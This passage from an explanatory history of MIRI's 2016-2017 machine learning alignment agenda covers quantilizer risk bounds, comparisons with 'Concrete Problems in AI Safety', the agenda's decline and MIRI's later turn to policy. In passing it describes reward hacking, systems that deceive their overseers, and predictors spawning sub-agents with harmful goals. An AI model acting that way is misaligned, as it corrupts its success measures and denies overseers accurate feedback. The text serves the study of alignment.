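Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution makes each surviving action $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other action impossible. (An action on the boundary may survive in part.) If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$, then $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm from action $a$ that the stated goal leaves out. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

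$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of sampling from the trusted distribution. This holds for any $c$, so the bound also covers harms the designers forgot.

Suppose one action in a million is disastrous under the trusted distribution, and $q$ is 0.01. The chance of disaster is then at most $0.000001/0.01$, or one in 10,000. The worst case occurs when all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%. In that case, a system that always takes the highest-ranked action could cause a disaster every time.

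No other method achieves more expected utility under the same guarantee. Because all the harm might come from a single action, the guarantee requires that no action become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. A quantilizer achieves the most expected utility possible by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If one in a billion of the plans a person might propose would cure cancer, $q$ would have to be about one in a billion for the system to choose such a plan reliably. The bound would then allow a billion times the ordinary risk. The guarantee is therefore useful only for tasks in which people acting normally would succeed fairly often and would very rarely cause a disaster.

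Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Two separate choices with $q = 0.01$ can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely. This does not matter if the harms of the two choices add up, but some harms depend on the combination. For example, a trading system that buys or sells one share each minute does nothing unusual at any step, but a million trades could spell out a malicious program in binary, which would do damage if another computer recorded and ran it. The example is contrived, but it rules out a general guarantee for a system that quantilizes each decision separately.

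Quantilizers also perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly. The trusted distribution may then be acceptable only because its large benefits offset its large harms, and a quantilizer can keep or multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the method to sequences of decisions in finite mathematical models and gave a reasonably fast algorithm for them. Applying it to powerful learning systems is harder. In a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of another kind of cautious AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In related work, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts methods for making agents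 cautious, first developed for small reinforcement learning problems, to language-model agents and provides formal guarantees.

### Comparison with "Concrete Problems" and agent foundations

MIRI's list has counterparts to four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei, Olah and four co-authors, including Christiano. The table follows Bensinger's chart in the July post. He warned that the chart was sometimes very rough.

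| Machine learning agenda | "Concrete Problems" | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional change | Ambiguity identification |
| Informed oversight | Scalable oversight | None listed |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Avoiding reward hacking | Realistic world-models |
| Impact measures | Avoiding negative side effects | Domesticity |

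The fifth concrete problem, safe exploration, is how a system can avoid causing harm while it is still learning how its environment works. Researchers routinely met this problem in existing systems and could study it with ordinary experiments. Amodei and his co-authors chose problems of this kind because they were the easiest to connect to existing AI research, whereas agent foundations started from the least understood problems. The machine learning agenda was in between, because Taylor and colleagues discussed systems that did not exist yet but also proposed some experiments that were possible in 2016. In one, researchers would plant glitches in an Atari-style game and look for learning methods that score well without exploiting them.

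Scalable oversight and informed oversight have similar names in the table but are different problems. Scalable oversight deals with human feedback that takes too much time or money to give often, while informed oversight deals with systems that may deceive the person giving it. A reader with unlimited time to rate stories would solve the first problem, but could still unknowingly reward plagiarism.

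In Bensinger's chart, robust human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimization and averting instrumental incentives have no counterpart in agent foundations. Taylor and colleagues, however, counted the agent foundations work on corrigibility as part of averting instrumental incentives. The chart also shows no machine learning counterpart for decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection.

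All three agendas bear on reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward by interfering with whatever measures its success. "Concrete Problems" approached it through existing research and present-day systems. MIRI's agent foundations work had mostly studied formal models of agents that have no clear boundary with their environment. Under the new agenda, MIRI planned to work on world-models in which designers could specify a goal such as having a real strawberry in the room.

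## Why did the machine learning agenda shrink, and what replaced it?

MIRI gave itself low scores for 2016 in the two areas that covered most of the machine learning agenda. Soares had forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each of five areas, and MIRI later scored the results from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Each score reflects only the largest technical result in an area, so ten modest results count the same as one. *2017 Updates and Strategy*, an April 2017 MIRI post in which Bensinger set out Soares's ideas, gives these figures.

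| Area | Forecast for 2016 | Score for 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Soares had made two areas much higher priorities for the year, error tolerance and value specification, and they were the only two that fell short. He had given Vingean reflection a lower priority because it seemed to need new tools, and logical induction then turned out to be one.

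These scores and the reasons given for them are MIRI's own. In MIRI's review of 2016, Bourgon wrote that work in the two weak areas was still very preliminary and that the team had spent less time on research than planned, partly because it was writing up results and proposals. Soares considered this one of MIRI's main mistakes of the year. But the writing also took time from the areas that did well. Error tolerance had received the same forecast of 3 and the same score of 1 in 2015, before the machine learning agenda existed, so Soares had been too optimistic about it two years in a row.

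His forecasts for 2017 covered only research that MIRI would make public. The forecasts for error tolerance and value specification are hard to check because MIRI had regrouped its research by the time it reviewed the year. It put most of the machine learning agenda into a new category called robust delegation, which scored 4. However, the main advances it listed there concerned how an agent can trust its successors and what goes wrong when a system optimizes an imperfect measure of success.

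### Shorter timelines and private research

In the April post, MIRI reported that its senior staff now expected AGI sooner. They still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by, say, 2035. One reason for the change was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten the best professionals without any large conceptual advance. This suggested that AI might need fewer new ideas to match people in other areas too. MIRI therefore gave more weight to the possibility that AGI would share features with existing machine learning systems.

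MIRI also planned to explore some new research directions in private until at least late 2017. It did not know whether the results would help people build AGI and did not want to shorten the time left for alignment research. Keeping the work private also meant that researchers didn't have to consider the risks of publication each time they found something.

MIRI reduced its work on the machine learning agenda that same year, even though the change of view should have favoured it. The agenda assumed that AGI would come soon and resemble deep learning, and MIRI was also hiring software engineers to test safety ideas related to machine learning.

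### Taylor's reasons for stopping

Taylor, who led the agenda, explained her own decision in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017). She had written it by mid-June, when Bensinger (2017) linked to it in MIRI's *June 2017 Newsletter*. She called the post a personal statement and did not speak for MIRI or the others involved.

Progress had been slow. Taylor, with Carey's help, had developed some concrete ideas about inductive ambiguity identification, but in retrospect that work looked like a dead end, though she was not highly confident. She and others understood many of the remaining problems slightly better than before, but their ideas were still too vague to lead towards solutions.

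She thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult, which she traced to how she had chosen them. She had included problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, typically because an existing method had a known flaw and she had a vague intuition that something better was possible. For example, a system that learns from a reward signal may pursue only the signal and not the things in the world behind it, whereas people seem to get their goals in some other way. This is a reason to think a solution exists, but it gives little guidance on how to find one.

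Researchers had stronger intuitions about the agent foundations problems. Before logical induction, they could already expect that some method would give good probabilities in the long run, so they knew what to look for. Taylor concluded that a strong intuition is a better guide even when it is wrong, because it rests on a definite model that research can test.

Taylor also preferred theory to experiments, and the problems did not suit pure theory. She could not say what would count as a solution to many of them. For instance, it was unclear whether the problem of giving a system goals about its environment could be stated in recognizable mathematical terms. She had come to think that this and some other central problems were philosophically hard, and that formalizing existing ideas about them would fail because the ideas were confused.

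The agenda was also more ambitious than agent foundations in that it tried to solve the whole alignment problem, including the choice of goal. This made the hardest parts of the problem obvious, while agent foundations could make progress on logical uncertainty without dealing with goals.

Finally, Taylor had spent little time on the agenda. She was working on logical induction around September 2016, spent the end of the year trying to understand why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, and in early 2017 turned to "benign induction" and then to questions of strategy. Benign induction is the problem of stopping a general method of prediction, such as Solomonoff's, from producing parts with harmful goals of their own. She thought these choices were mostly correct, but conceded that they had made "the official story somewhat misleading".

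In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) wrote that it considered the agenda's problems highly important and regularly returned to them, but had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research. Taylor agreed that the problems were hard. But MIRI had promised that half its team would spend most of their time on the agenda for at least a year, and the agenda's leader spent most of that period on other things, so the work done was limited evidence of how tractable the eight problems were.

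The work on the agenda was also mainly theoretical. The 2016 paper had proposed experiments, and Carey had set up machine learning software for a project with LaVictoire, but MIRI's reviews of 2016 and 2017 list no experimental results from the agenda. Taylor's experience is therefore good evidence that a small group of theorists would struggle with these problems, but weaker evidence about what a team of experimenters could have done.

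An outside donor who compared AI safety charities on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of 2017 also concluded that MIRI's 2016 shift towards machine learning was smaller than it had looked. The donor had thought the shift was a mistake, but judged from MIRI's publications that most of its work was still on agent foundations, which few people elsewhere would do. Although the donor could see only MIRI's public research, Taylor's description of her own year supports the same conclusion.

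### The departures

MIRI announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined as full-time researchers. MIRI linked these changes to a shift in its research priorities. In another newsletter that year, MIRI announced that Carey was leaving to work with Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute.

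Soares had listed five people on the machine learning side in August 2016. Three of them had now left, and a fourth, Armstrong, was an associate based in Oxford. Two of the newcomers, Demski and Benson-Tilsen, had been on the agent foundations side of the same list. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, less than the $2.25 million it had estimated, and said the main reason was the loss of the machine learning agenda's researchers, who had left on good terms.

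Still, the agenda was in trouble before they left. On 21 March, four months before the newsletter, Soares recorded forecasts of 1 for both error tolerance and value specification. By April, Taylor was working with Eisenstat and Garrabrant on benign induction, which MIRI considered closer to agent foundations than to her own agenda.

MIRI had more money than ever, so it could also have tried to replace the people it lost. In December it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, but it wanted them mainly for its new research directions.

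### Doubts about aligning systems like today's

*MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, published on 1 December 2017, explained what MIRI hoped to achieve with the new directions. MIRI worked backwards from a good long-term future, which first required someone to end the period in which a badly designed AGI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was to use a task-directed AGI with only the capabilities needed for that job. To align even this system, its developers would have to know what problem each part was solving and why the parts were safe together. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to allow this "after the fact without long, multi-year delays", so it wanted to steer developers towards more suitable designs early.

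This plan kept the machine learning agenda's goal of task-directed AI. But Taylor and her colleagues had taken machine learning technology as given and looked for ways to use it safely, while MIRI now wanted to change the technology. In *2018 Update*, published that November, Soares (2018) wrote that even after major progress in making current systems more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice".

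If MIRI already believed this in early 2017, the puzzle largely disappears. For someone who expects AGI to resemble machine learning and also expects that nobody will be able to align it, shorter timelines make it more urgent to find another kind of system and less useful to design safeguards for the expected one.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. MIRI stated the doubt most clearly after the agenda had shrunk, and did not give it as the reason. Taylor didn't mention it either, and she was still thinking about how to use machine learning systems safely. Soares accepted that the easiest way to build an AGI that people could align might be to use descendants of deep learning. He also wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's research would matter mostly because it could be applied directly to deep learning systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI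 would come, and he did not want a strategy that was safe only if it came soon.

Difficulty is the best-supported reason for the agenda's decline, because both Taylor and MIRI cited it. The departures probably made the decline faster and harder to reverse. The doubt about systems like today's better explains why MIRI assigned its new engineers to other work.

### The new research directions

Agent foundations continued and expanded. In 2017 Garrabrant reorganized it into four topics, which he and Demski later presented as aspects of embedded agency, the problems an agent faces when it is part of, and smaller than, the world it reasons about. Two of the topics, decision theory and world-models, carried over from 2014. Robust delegation covers handing a task to a successor or an AI system that one has to trust. The fourth topic, subsystem alignment, was new and concerns systems whose parts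 may work against each other. MIRI named Taylor's writing on benign induction among the discussions that led to this topic, so some of the work she did in place of the machine learning agenda became part of MIRI's main programme.

MIRI also pursued the directions it had begun exploring in 2017, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce error. Gradient descent produces working systems without revealing how they work. Soares wanted a method that was as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. It did not have to be as fast or as easy to use, and he warned that it would not be classifying images any time soon.

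The researchers also wanted to understand parts of thinking well enough to make them transparent, and to build software for studying some of the deeper alignment problems. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Engineers could contribute to this work without a background in machine learning, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

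Although the new directions involved software, they had more in common with agent foundations than with the machine learning agenda. Soares told potential recruits that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. He connected the new work to his 2015 idea of a second line of attack on alignment, but acknowledged that it was much closer to agent foundations than many of the ideas he'd had in mind then.

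Both programmes were what Soares called deconfusion, research that produces clearer concepts rather than working technology. His example was infinity. At ten, he was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By 20, he could think about it clearly because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

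Soares thought people were similarly confused about AI. A chess program reasons only about a board, and some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. But he could not say exactly what that meant. Ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world even though they thought spirits filled the forest, so reasoning about the real world cannot require an accurate picture of it. He worried that developers could build AGI without answering such questions, just as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

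This standard makes progress hard to judge. Soares admitted that the evidence for it was mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. The machine learning agenda also lacked clear criteria for a solution, which Taylor counted against it.

### Nondisclosed by default

In 2018 MIRI made its research nondisclosed by default, so it kept results internal unless it decided to release them. Soares's main worry was that nobody can tell in advance what a clearer concept will lead to. In his comparison, an alignment result could be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This keeps track of errors but does not make computers faster, so a similar alignment result would be safe to publish. A result could also be like probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. That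 kind of result might help people build AGI before anyone could align it.

Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. He and other researchers reported that they held back from ideas whose risks they had not yet considered, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. He expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably, though these reports were the main evidence he gave.

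Soares also expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would get less outside feedback, and would give donors less to judge it by. Other researchers would lose the benefit of its results. MIRI planned to offset some of the recruiting problems, and Soares was not very worried about slowing others down, because he thought few of them got much from its unfinished work. He expected most of the other drawbacks to take full effect. The policy made it nearly impossible for donors or reviewers to tell whether the new directions were going better than the machine learning agenda had.

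The policy also conflicted with one purpose of that agenda, to draw machine learning researchers into alignment. Soares now wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence the field, because most work motivated by AGI safety already had that aim. Taylor had moved in the same direction. In 2016 she had seen it as a strength of the agenda that outsiders could understand it. By 2017 she still considered this a slight advantage, but she thought that people outside alignment were worse at telling good research from bad, and that writing for them could encourage worse work.

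### After 2018

The new directions lasted until 2020. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), written by MIRI's new chief executive, put policy and communications ahead of research because alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI closed its agent foundations team the same year (Demski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). By December 2025, MIRI was supporting only "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research,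 and its main aim was to stop the race to build superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). That year, Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's governance researchers drafted an international agreement to halt development. In 2026, MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China was willing to take part in global AI governance.
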